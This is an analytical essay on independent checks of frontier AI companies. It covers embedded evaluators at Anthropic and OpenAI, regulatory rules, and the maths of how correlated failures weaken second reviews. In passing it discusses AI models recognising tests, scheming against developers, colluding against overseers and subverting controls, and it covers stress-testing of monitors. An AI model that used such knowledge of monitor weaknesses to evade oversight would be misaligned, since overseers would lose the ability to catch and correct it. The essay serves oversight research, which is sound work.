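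Tests of the finished model can come too late as well. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, which a test of the model alone can't assess. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, adds that models may recognise when somebody is testing them.

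#### Staged reviews and safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it moves from staff use to release. The company has also introduced safety cases, the kind of structured argument that Buhl and colleagues sketched for the debate method.

The release review could serve as a later check on the decision to let staff use the model, because its reviewers can look at how the model has behaved since then. However, it covers only models that OpenAI wants to release, so a model that stays inside the company never gets this second review. Reviewers who start from the previous stage's safety case also start from its conclusion, which may make their review less independent.

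OpenAI has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, though somebody still has to notice the problem and give the order. Few of the checks considered so far offer such a quick way to reverse a decision.

#### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic assesses the dangers from its own models in published risk reports, and METR reviews parts of these reports afterwards. METR (2026) assessed the 11 February version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, and published its review on 12 March. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August 2026 report and disputes part of the company's judgement, took longer. It came out on 5 November, after METR had published its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

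A delay of one to three months is acceptable if the danger builds slowly or if the review is meant to improve the next report. The review can help explain what the model did in the meantime, but it comes too late to prevent it.

These reviews also begin from the company's conclusions, which the own-evidence test doesn't allow. Evaluators have to read an argument to find its flaws, but they can first record their own estimate from the raw evidence. METR had plenty of raw evidence, because Anthropic gave it extensive non-public data along with a private version of the August report. It is unclear whether METR's staff formed a view before they read the report.

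### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company supplies equipment and workspace and can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is in early discussions with several other organisations.

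A developer's right to redact can matter a lot even without a veto. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly how much of the supporting evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning themselves.

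In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations with considerably different assignments: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research's stay is the longest with a published length. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will examine training, testing and internal use, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. The terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms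 the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose any refusal to confirm.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. From early December, Transluce's staff will have six weeks to examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw reasoning. They will also see selected internal evaluations, many transcripts and the safety-case documents. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on each request for more access. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

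Transluce controls its report, except that OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information and the report may not include anything about internal-only models. The second restriction is severe because people outside OpenAI have no other way to test those models. But the full, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which exists to oversee the company's executives, and Transluce may also take a disagreement directly to that committee. An evaluator without this option has to persuade the people who made the original decision that they were wrong.

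Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that OpenAI also wanted time to fix the problems assessors found before they published them. Such a delay is normal and sensible for a security hole, but if the finding is that a model in use is deceptive, the public has to rely on the company to act in the meantime.

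| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, including internal tools | Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto the report | No veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Redaction of confidential information; OpenAI must confirm what employees disclose | No veto |
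| METR at OpenAI | Transcripts, saved models and monitoring records from one training run | Redaction of confidential information; OpenAI can request a delay | No veto |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety-case documents | Redaction of non-public information; nothing on internal-only models | No veto, but reports to a board committee |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models in training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers | No veto |

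Critics focused on the evaluators' limited access at OpenAI. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that employees are the ones who tell evaluators what they have overlooked. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

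The complaint about employees seems to me the most serious for a downstream check. An evaluator who chooses from a list of documents can only find problems that somebody at the company has written down and agreed to share.

### Can an evaluator who depends on access be independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the audit. He also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove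 its supervisor.

Financial dependence is less of a concern with METR than with most auditors. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to models and free use of them. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, and OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator who works in a company's building and on its machines will find operational dependence hard to avoid entirely.

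The best evidence in the evaluators' favour is that they have published things their hosts can't have welcomed. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a safety threshold, and disclosed how much of its best evidence the company had removed. An organisation that put its access first could have softened both. There is also a practical argument for accepting some dependence, because an evaluator that needs nothing from a company is free of pressure but can't examine models before release, and can never examine those used only inside the company.

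The agreements are meant to reveal when a company puts pressure on its evaluators. Apollo regards the right to explain the limits of its work as essential, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. This should work quite well when the company refuses a request outright. It works less well when an evaluator, hoping to be invited back next year, never asks for awkward records or gives in over a redaction. The company also chooses its evaluators, so it can favour agreeable ones without pressuring anyone.

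METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows one way to reduce a company's control over when it is assessed. METR assessed each participating developer as a whole, with access to its most capable internal models, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. A company can't avoid such an assessment by keeping a model unreleased, but it can decline to take part. The participants also approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

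These ties mainly affect whether an evaluator reports what it finds. An evaluator without them could still miss what the company missed, much as Ghanem's two firms share no owner but license the same AI model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught their models to do well on those benchmarks. If so, an evaluator that uses the same benchmark will reach the same wrong answer however it is funded.

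Distinguishing paid from unpaid evaluators seems to me less useful than asking whether an evaluator can choose its own methods and raw evidence. By that measure, METR's planned assessment of OpenAI's training run looks better than a review of a finished risk report, even though METR carries out both and depends on the company's permission for both.

### What Article 14 and the White House accord require

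Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of this requirement as reducing the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. These duties strengthen the sign-off but don't provide for anyone to review it afterward.

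The article adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, and those are among the most likely uses.

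Requiring the two people to confirm separately makes this a stronger check than a joint decision by a committee. But the action waits for both of them, so their confirmations count as one sign-off, as with the two physicians in the first stage of Utah's pilot. Both people also start from the match the system proposed, and a close lookalike could fool them both. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

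Gaube and colleagues describe at least three layers of oversight, some of which could include a downstream check. In real-time oversight, a person corrects single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist amends an AI-written report. In systemic oversight, developers watch results over many cases and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who uses reports from patients to require retraining. This check could pass all four tests for later patients, because the reports contain evidence the radiologist didn't have and the officer can act on them. Article 14 doesn't require such a check, though other articles of the Act cover monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

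In the United States the comparable commitment is voluntary. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. In December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they have a standard to audit against.

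The accord might not add a new check at every company, since Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its four embedded assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. A promise to hire an auditor also doesn't establish what the auditor may see, whether it will publish its findings, or whether anyone must withdraw a model after a bad finding.

### The counts for monitors, red teams and release decisions

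Transluce's pilot is the only arrangement here that might count as an independent check, and only for the released models it examines. Its staff can run their own tests, and the board committee gives them access to someone who could act on the findings. They also receive OpenAI's safety-case documents, so whether the pilot counts depends on whether they reach a judgement before reading them. The published terms for the other evaluators don't require the release decision to be reopened after an adverse finding.

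| Sign-off | Later check | Timing | Approved cases | Own evidence | Power to reverse | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI monitor or filter passes an agent's activity (Pistillo and colleagues) | None in the usual sequence | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Human reviewer clears a flag (Pistillo and colleagues) | None in the usual sequence | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI pass activity | METR's stress tests | Yes | No, new attacks only | Yes | Can lead to repairs, not to a review of past activity | 0 |
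| OpenAI's monitors pass activity in its largest training run | METR's planned assessment | Yes | A sample, including unflagged activity | Yes | No rule for acting on findings | 0 |
| Committee or executive releases a model | Red team and pre-release evaluations | No, before release | – | Yes | Advice only | 0 |
| OpenAI approves a model for staff use | Review before release | Yes | Only models proposed for release | Not established | Yes | 0 |
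| Anthropic judges a model's risk acceptable | METR's reviews of risk reports | One to three months later | Reviewed sections only | Raw data, but also Anthropic's conclusions | No rule for acting on findings | 0 |
| Anthropic's safety decisions | METR's embedded team | Depends on the assessment | Yes, within its access | Yes | No rule for acting on findings | 0 |
| OpenAI's safety decisions | Apollo's embedded team | Yes | Selected models and records | Yes | No rule for acting on findings | 0 |
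| OpenAI releases a model | Transluce's pilot | Yes | A handful of models | Only if staff judge before reading the safety case | Through the board committee | 1 on those models if so, otherwise 0 |
| First person confirms a biometric match (Article 14) | Second person's confirmation | No, before any action | All, unless the law waives the rule | Separate judgement of the same match | Can block | 0 |
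| Company decisions under the White House accord | Outside auditors | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | 0 |

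## How shared failures reduce the value of a second check

A downstream check can pass all four tests and still miss most of the bad cases that the final reviewer missed. Engineers who design nuclear plants, flight controls and railway signals have worked on this problem for about fifty years, and most of their formulas also apply to people and AI systems that review outputs.

### The product rule and the conditional miss rate

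Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of them bad, and a reviewer who misses 20% of bad outputs checks them all. Twenty bad outputs get through. A second reviewer, who also misses 20% when working alone, then checks everything the first one approved. If the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, the second misses 20% of the remaining 20, and four get through. The chance that both miss a bad output is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, by the *product rule* for independent events.

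The rule that holds in every case is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

The last term is the conditional miss rate. The product rule uses the second reviewer's ordinary miss rate instead, which is correct only if the first reviewer's misses are no harder to catch than other bad outputs. The 20 bad outputs that reach the second reviewer are not a random sample of the 100, because the first reviewer has already missed them all. With a conditional miss rate of 60%, the second reviewer misses 12 of them.

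To learn how often two reviewers miss the same bad output, an organisation has to compare which cases each of them missed. Their separate miss rates are not enough, because if each misses 20 of the same 100 bad outputs, they may have anywhere from zero to 20 misses in common.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

Two people who never communicate can still make the same mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), which they wrote for NASA. NASA was interested in having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output to control an aircraft.

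They illustrate the point with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so the product rule predicts two tails in 25% of trials. The true figure is the average of 0.4² and 0.6², which is 26%. Neither coin affects the other, but a tail on the first makes it more likely that both are under the condition that favours tails.

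For reviewers, let a(x) be the chance that the first one misses a particular bad output x, and b(x) the chance that the second one does. If they work separately, both miss that output with probability a(x) × b(x). Averaged over all bad outputs, this gives

P(both miss) = average of a × average of b + Cov(a, b).

The last term, the *covariance*, is defined as the average of the product minus the product of the averages, so the equation follows by rearranging. Eckhardt and Lee's result covers two programs drawn from the same population of programmers. In that case, a and b are the same function, and the covariance becomes that function's variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from case to case. The coins' variance is 0.01, which equals the gap between 25% and 26%. Ghanem uses the version with a covariance, which also applies to two checkers of different kinds.

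The covariance between the two reviewers' miss rates can't be negative if the same cases are hard for both. Of any two bad outputs, the harder one is at least as likely to fool each reviewer, so the product of the two reviewers' differences in miss rate is never negative. The average of that product over all pairs is twice the covariance. The covariance is zero only in special cases, such as when one reviewer's miss rate is the same for every bad output.

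This effect can be large. Suppose that 80 of the 100 bad outputs are easy to catch and 20 are hard, and that each reviewer misses 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. Each reviewer then misses 4 easy and 16 hard outputs, or 20 in total, as before. Of the 20 that the first reviewer misses, the second also misses 80% of the hard ones and 5% of the easy ones, which is 12.8 + 0.2 = 13. So 13 bad outputs get through instead of the four expected under the product rule, and the conditional miss rate is 65%.

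Very accurate checkers have the same problem. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, each program fails on only two inputs in 10,000. About 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest inputs cause a tenth of them to fail. It would take 17 programs to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough under the product rule. Eckhardt and Lee chose these difficulty levels for illustration because nobody had measured real ones. Experiments with human programmers and later with AI coding agents have since found more joint failures than the product rule predicts.

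### How different methods can beat the product rule

The covariance can be negative if the second checker is good at the cases that the first finds hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, and showed that different decisions during development make different failures likely. In the table below, every second check misses 20 of the 100 bad outputs when it works alone. The first reviewer is the one from the last example, and "easy" and "hard" describe the cases from that reviewer's point of view.

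| Second check | Misses among 80 easy outputs | Misses among 20 hard outputs | Bad outputs that pass both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the same outputs hard | 5% | 80% | 13 |
| Finds all outputs equally hard | 20% | 20% | 4 |
| Finds the first reviewer's hard outputs easy | 23.75% | 5% | 1.75 |

A less accurate check can therefore be the better second check. One that misses 40% of both the easy and the hard bad outputs lets eight through, compared with 13 for a more accurate reviewer that has the same weaknesses as the first.

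An experiment with simulated railway signalling programs suggests that such differences do occur. Researchers trained computer science students either to read code for faults or to test how the program behaved. The students then looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) used results from 27 code readers and 36 testers to get a miss rate for each fault and method. They then calculated how many faults various combinations of the methods would leave undetected.

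| Combination | Faults left in program 1 | Faults left in program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, by the product rule | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In program 2, the mixed pair did better than the product rule predicts because the two methods tended to miss different faults. For example, 94% of testers and 15% of readers missed one fault, while 28% of testers and 81% of readers missed another. In program 1, the covariance was slightly positive, but the mixed pair still did better than two people using the same method.

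These are calculations from individual results, since no reader and tester worked in sequence, and eight faults per program is a small sample. Littlewood and colleagues concede that separately written programs may rarely beat the product rule in practice, but find it more plausible that methods of finding faults could do so. They also prove, more generally, that if two rounds of one method leave as much unreliability in a program as two rounds of another, one round of each leaves less, unless both methods have the same miss rate on every fault.

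### The coincident-failure ratio

Ghanem proposes a way to measure how far two roles depart from the product rule. Take an AI "builder" that writes software and a "verifier" that looks for flaws in it. Their *coincident-failure ratio* is

ρ = share of programs that are flawed and pass the verifier ÷ (builder's flaw rate × verifier's ordinary miss rate).

The ordinary miss rate comes from flaws planted independently of the builder. Suppose 10% of the builder's programs are flawed and the verifier misses 20% of planted flaws. The product rule predicts that 2% of all programs will be flawed and pass. If 6% do, the ratio of actual to predicted is 3, so the verifier misses the builder's own flaws three times as often as planted ones. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio below 1 means the two do better together than if they failed independently, which Littlewood and Miller's theory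 allows.

The same idea applies to two reviewers if we divide the second reviewer's miss rate on bad outputs the first one missed by the second reviewer's ordinary miss rate. For the reviewers who find the same 20 outputs hard, the ratio is 65% ÷ 20% = 3.25. The ratio is misleading without the ordinary miss rate. At a ratio of 5, a second check that ordinarily misses 20% of bad outputs catches none of the first reviewer's misses, while one that ordinarily misses 2% catches 90% of them.

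Ghanem recommends estimating the ratio with a set of test cases in which some flaws come from the builder and others from a separate source, along with matching cases without flaws. An organisation should calculate a ratio for each type of flaw, because a verifier may be independent of a builder on memory errors but share its mistakes about who may access an account. It should also repeat the measurement whenever either model changes, and keep the test cases secret so that nobody can tune a system to pass them.

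A high ratio can have different causes. The verifier may share the builder's blind spots because both learned from the same training data, or the builder's flaws may be harder for anyone to find than the planted ones. A different kind of verifier would help in the first case but probably not in the second. An organisation could distinguish the two by running several quite different verifiers on the same test cases.

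### The beta factor

Engineers often have to estimate shared failures before they have enough data to measure them, so they start by looking for what the components have in common. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, distinguishes a *root cause*, the reason a component failed, from a *coupling factor*, the reason several components were exposed to it. If damp air disables all the gas detectors in a room, the damp is the root cause and the shared room is the coupling factor. For two reviewers, the root cause might be an ambiguous instruction and the coupling factor the handbook they both use. Rewriting the instruction fixes that one problem, while giving the second reviewer a different source of guidance also protects against undiscovered errors in the handbook.

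Ghanem lists six things that AI systems may share: training data, ancestor models, training procedure, surrounding tools, verification method, and the standard they judge against. Buying the second model from a different vendor changes the training procedure and perhaps the model's ancestry, but vendors train on much of the same public text.

The *beta-factor model*, introduced in the nuclear industry in 1974, represents all the dependence between components with one number. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause, which the model assumes disables every component at once. Engineers can estimate β from past failures or from a checklist. According to Rausand, the checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has about 40 questions and gives values from 0.5% to 5% for the part that processes signals and from 1% to 10%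 for sensors and final elements such as valves. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, puts the typical β at about 10%.

If each reviewer misses 20 of 100 bad outputs and β is 10%, two of those 20 would fool every reviewer. Each reviewer's other 18 misses are among the remaining 98 bad outputs and are unrelated to the other reviewers' misses.

| Number of reviewers in sequence | Bad outputs left if all misses are unrelated | Bad outputs left if β is 10% |
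|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 2.0 |

The second reviewer is nearly as useful as the product rule predicts, but adding more reviewers cannot bring the total below two. Jones reaches the same conclusion about hardware: when the failure rate is low and common causes are significant, using more than two or three identical units usually adds little.

The basic β-factor model crudely assumes that a shared cause disables either one component or all of them, so it cannot represent, for example, an ambiguous instruction that misleads three reviewers out of five. In *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat found 20 versions of the model, several of which address this limitation. They report that the original works well for pairs but underestimates the reliability of systems with more backups. Rausand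 adds that analysts who lower β after removing a shared cause often forget to lower the total failure rate, so the model counts the prevented failures as independent.

Typical values of β for hardware are also a poor guide to human judgement. Two reviewers with the same training may read a misleading answer the same way every time, whereas even valves from the same factory wear out at different times.

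### Dependence levels in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have a separate method for errors made by people, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. The NRC, the United States nuclear regulator, issued a draft of the THERP handbook in 1980. An analyst rates how strongly one task depends on the one before it, using five levels. Each level has a formula that converts N, the ordinary chance of an error in the second task, into the chance of that error after the first task has gone wrong. The table applies the formulas to the 20 bad outputs that the first reviewer let through, once with a second reviewer who ordinarily misses 20% of bad outputs and once with an excellent one who ordinarily misses 1%.

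| Dependence | Conditional miss rate | Bad outputs left if N is 20% | Bad outputs left if N is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 4 | 0.2 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 12 | 10.1 |
| Complete | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The formulas all have the form d + (1 − d)N, where d is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. It is as though the second person repeated the first one's error with probability d and otherwise worked independently. The conditional miss rate therefore can't fall below d, however skilled the second reviewer is. At high dependence, replacing an ordinary second reviewer with one who makes a twentieth as many mistakes only reduces the bad outputs from 12 to about 10. Keeping the ordinary reviewer but reducing the dependence from high to low reduces them to about 5.

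The handbook's values for d come from judgement rather than measurement, and Yang and Park set out to revise them in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. The analyst also uses judgement to choose the level, and in this example moving from moderate to high nearly doubles the number of bad outputs left. In a newer NRC method, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the situation for the next person, then recalculates that person's chance of error. For AI oversight, the analyst might check whether a first approval shortens the time for the second review or removes a warning from the screen.

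### The effective number of reviewers on a panel

Another common formula describes a panel whose members judge the same case and combine their answers. If the panel has k reviewers and the average correlation between their errors is r, the *effective number of reviewers* is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

Suppose k people each estimate a quantity with the same error variance v, and any two people's errors have correlation r. Their average has an error variance of v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k, while the average of n independent estimates has an error variance of v/n. These are equal when n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r). Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.25 therefore carry as much information as 2.5 independent ones. Adding reviewers with the same correlation can't raise that number above four, because n approaches 1/r as k grows.

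The correlation between reviewers' errors is a good guide to how much noise remains in a panel's average score, and a rough guide to how much remains in a vote. It doesn't directly give the catch rate of a later check, which depends on how often that check misses bad outputs that all earlier reviewers approved. A correlation calculated across all outputs also includes false alarms and good outputs that both reviewers passed, which don't directly affect that rate.

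Even a correlation calculated only on bad outputs isn't enough when there are more than two checks. Suppose two groups have ten reviewers each. Every reviewer misses 20% of bad outputs, and the correlation between any two reviewers in the same group is 0.5. Both groups then have an effective number of about 1.8.

- In the first group, a third of the bad outputs are difficult. Each reviewer misses 60% of those and none of the rest.
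- In the second group, about 11 of the 100 bad outputs fool everyone, and each reviewer misses 10% of the others.

If the reviewers work in sequence and any of them can stop an output, two reviewers from either group let 12 bad outputs through. With all ten reviewers, about 0.2 get through in the first group and 11 in the second. For a similar reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could describe how programs fail together, so they modelled the difficulty of each input instead.

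The value of extra reviewers also depends on whether they vote or can each stop an output. Suppose a bad output fools 60% of qualified reviewers. A majority vote of three reviewers will approve it 65% of the time, and a larger panel will approve it even more often because most reviewers are fooled. If any one of the three can stop it, it gets through only 22% of the time (0.6³), but giving each reviewer a veto also stops more good outputs.

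### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

In the psychologist James Reason's *Swiss cheese model*, a system's protections are like slices of cheese, with holes where they fail. An accident normally happens only when the holes line up. Several AI companies similarly describe their safety work as *defence in depth*, meaning several layers of protection that don't each have to be perfect.

Dung and Mai show how much the value of additional checks depends on whether they fail independently. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time are safer together than one that fails 1% of the time if their failures are independent, because all ten would fail together only once in ten billion cases. If the ten always fail together, they fail 10% of the time, which is ten times as often as the single technique.

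They then ask which of these pictures better fits seven methods for making AI systems safe. Three of the methods, RLHF, AI feedback and debate, are familiar from training. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. *Representation engineering* finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own. In *iterated amplification*, people split hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to solve, then use the combined work to train a stronger system.

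Dung and Mai compare these methods under seven conditions:

- **Cost:** the method makes AI too expensive or too weak for developers to adopt it.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behaviour in many other areas.
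- **Evaluation:** judging a piece of work is about as hard as producing it.
- **Generalisation:** good behaviour in training doesn't carry over safely to new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai think the method could fail under that condition.

| Method | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
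| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

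The three methods that developers can most easily adopt, RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, have almost identical failure modes, so stacking them adds layers with much the same weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair because the only definite failure they share is generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them. They also suggest that a method with unusual weaknesses may deserve more funding than a more reliable one that fails alongside the rest. The less accurate second check that let only eight bad outputs through was useful for the same reason, since its failures overlapped less with those of the first check.

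Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. A "yes" means a chance of failure too large to ignore, which could be 2% or 90%. Two methods with a "yes" in the same column might also fail on different occasions. If two models both try to deceive their trainers, for example, one training method might catch only the first and the other only the second. Readers therefore can't calculate a conditional miss rate or a covariance from the table, and counting its matches would give a rare condition the same weight as a common one.

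Some of the table's entries are also debatable. For example, iterated amplification is listed as not prone to deception or collusion, but according to the accompanying discussion it may be prone to both. And the most varied combinations may be impossible to build, because Scientist AI requires different training methods from those developers use today.

The analysis can identify likely coupling factors, which give specific reasons to expect the familiar methods to fail together. Anyone who multiplies the methods' failure rates would first have to address those reasons.

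### Tools and proofs that fail differently

A second check can be a fixed-rule tool or a formal proof instead of another person or AI model. Software engineers have analysers that search code for known kinds of error and programs that feed it unusual inputs until something crashes. They can also prove formally that a program meets its *specification*, a precise statement of what it must do. A tool that detects illegal uses of memory, for example, doesn't rely on learned expectations of what code looks like, so it won't miss an error because the error looks familiar. Where such tools or proofs exist, Ghanem prefers them to AI reviewers and would allow AI systems more freedom to act.

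These tools don't catch every kind of error. An analyser finds the kinds its designers anticipated, and crash testing won't reveal a program that leaks data without crashing. Engineers have proved that the core of the seL4 operating system meets its specification, but the proof depends on assumptions about the hardware and the software that translates the code for the machine.

None of these tools can check whether the specification itself is right. Suppose a bank intends to require a manager's approval for refunds above £1,000, but someone writes £10,000 in the specification. An AI model writes the program, and a proof establishes that it requires approval for refunds above £10,000. The proof is correct, but a £9,000 refund still goes out without a manager seeing it. A second proof or another analyser would accept the same program, because it would check the program against the same specification.

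In the running example, suppose that 17 of the 20 bad outputs that pass the first review break a written rule, and the other three comply with a rule that is wrong. A perfect rule-checking tool would stop all 17, far more than a second reviewer who repeats most of the first one's mistakes would stop. But it would let the other three through, as would any other tool that applies the same rules.

Ghanem assigns the task of correcting the specification to whoever the system is meant to serve, but acknowledges that they can be wrong too. They will need evidence from outside the specification, such as a customer's complaint about a refund or, in Utah's acne pilot, a patient's irritated skin. Much of what AI systems produce, including most advice, has no formal specification, so no one can prove that it meets one.

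## When a second check costs more than it saves

A second check may not be worth having even if it fails on quite different cases from the first. The checker's time costs money, cases wait longer, and the checker will sometimes stop a case that was fine. Whether the check is worthwhile depends mainly on how much harm a miss does. It also depends on how the check changes the first reviewer's behaviour, which economists have studied in courts and political scientists in nuclear security.

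### The break-even loss

Suppose 1% of an AI system's outputs are bad and the final reviewer misses 20% of those. A second check would catch 40% of the reviewer's misses, so its conditional miss rate is 60%. Each check costs $2. The check also stops 1% of good outputs by mistake, and each of these false alarms costs $100 in delay and rework. The check saves more than it costs if

share of bad cases × first miss rate × catch rate on those misses × loss per bad case > cost of checking + cost of false alarms.

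The first three terms multiply to 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.0008, so the check catches eight bad outputs in every 10,000. Its cost is about $2 + 0.01 × $100 = $3 per output. If a bad output does $10,000 of harm, the check saves $8 per output and easily pays for itself. If a bad output does $1,000 of harm, the check saves only 80 cents. The two sides balance at a loss of $3,750, which moves a long way when the other figures change:

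| Version of the example | Misses caught per 10,000 outputs | Cost per 10,000 outputs | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 | $30,000 | $3,750 |
| Check catches 80% of the misses | 16 | $30,000 | $1,875 |
| False alarms on 5% of good outputs | 8 | $70,000 | $8,750 |
| A third check, which catches 40% of what remains | 4.8 | $30,000 | $6,250 |
| Check covers only the riskiest 1,000 outputs, which contain 15 of the 20 misses | 6 | $3,000 | $500 |

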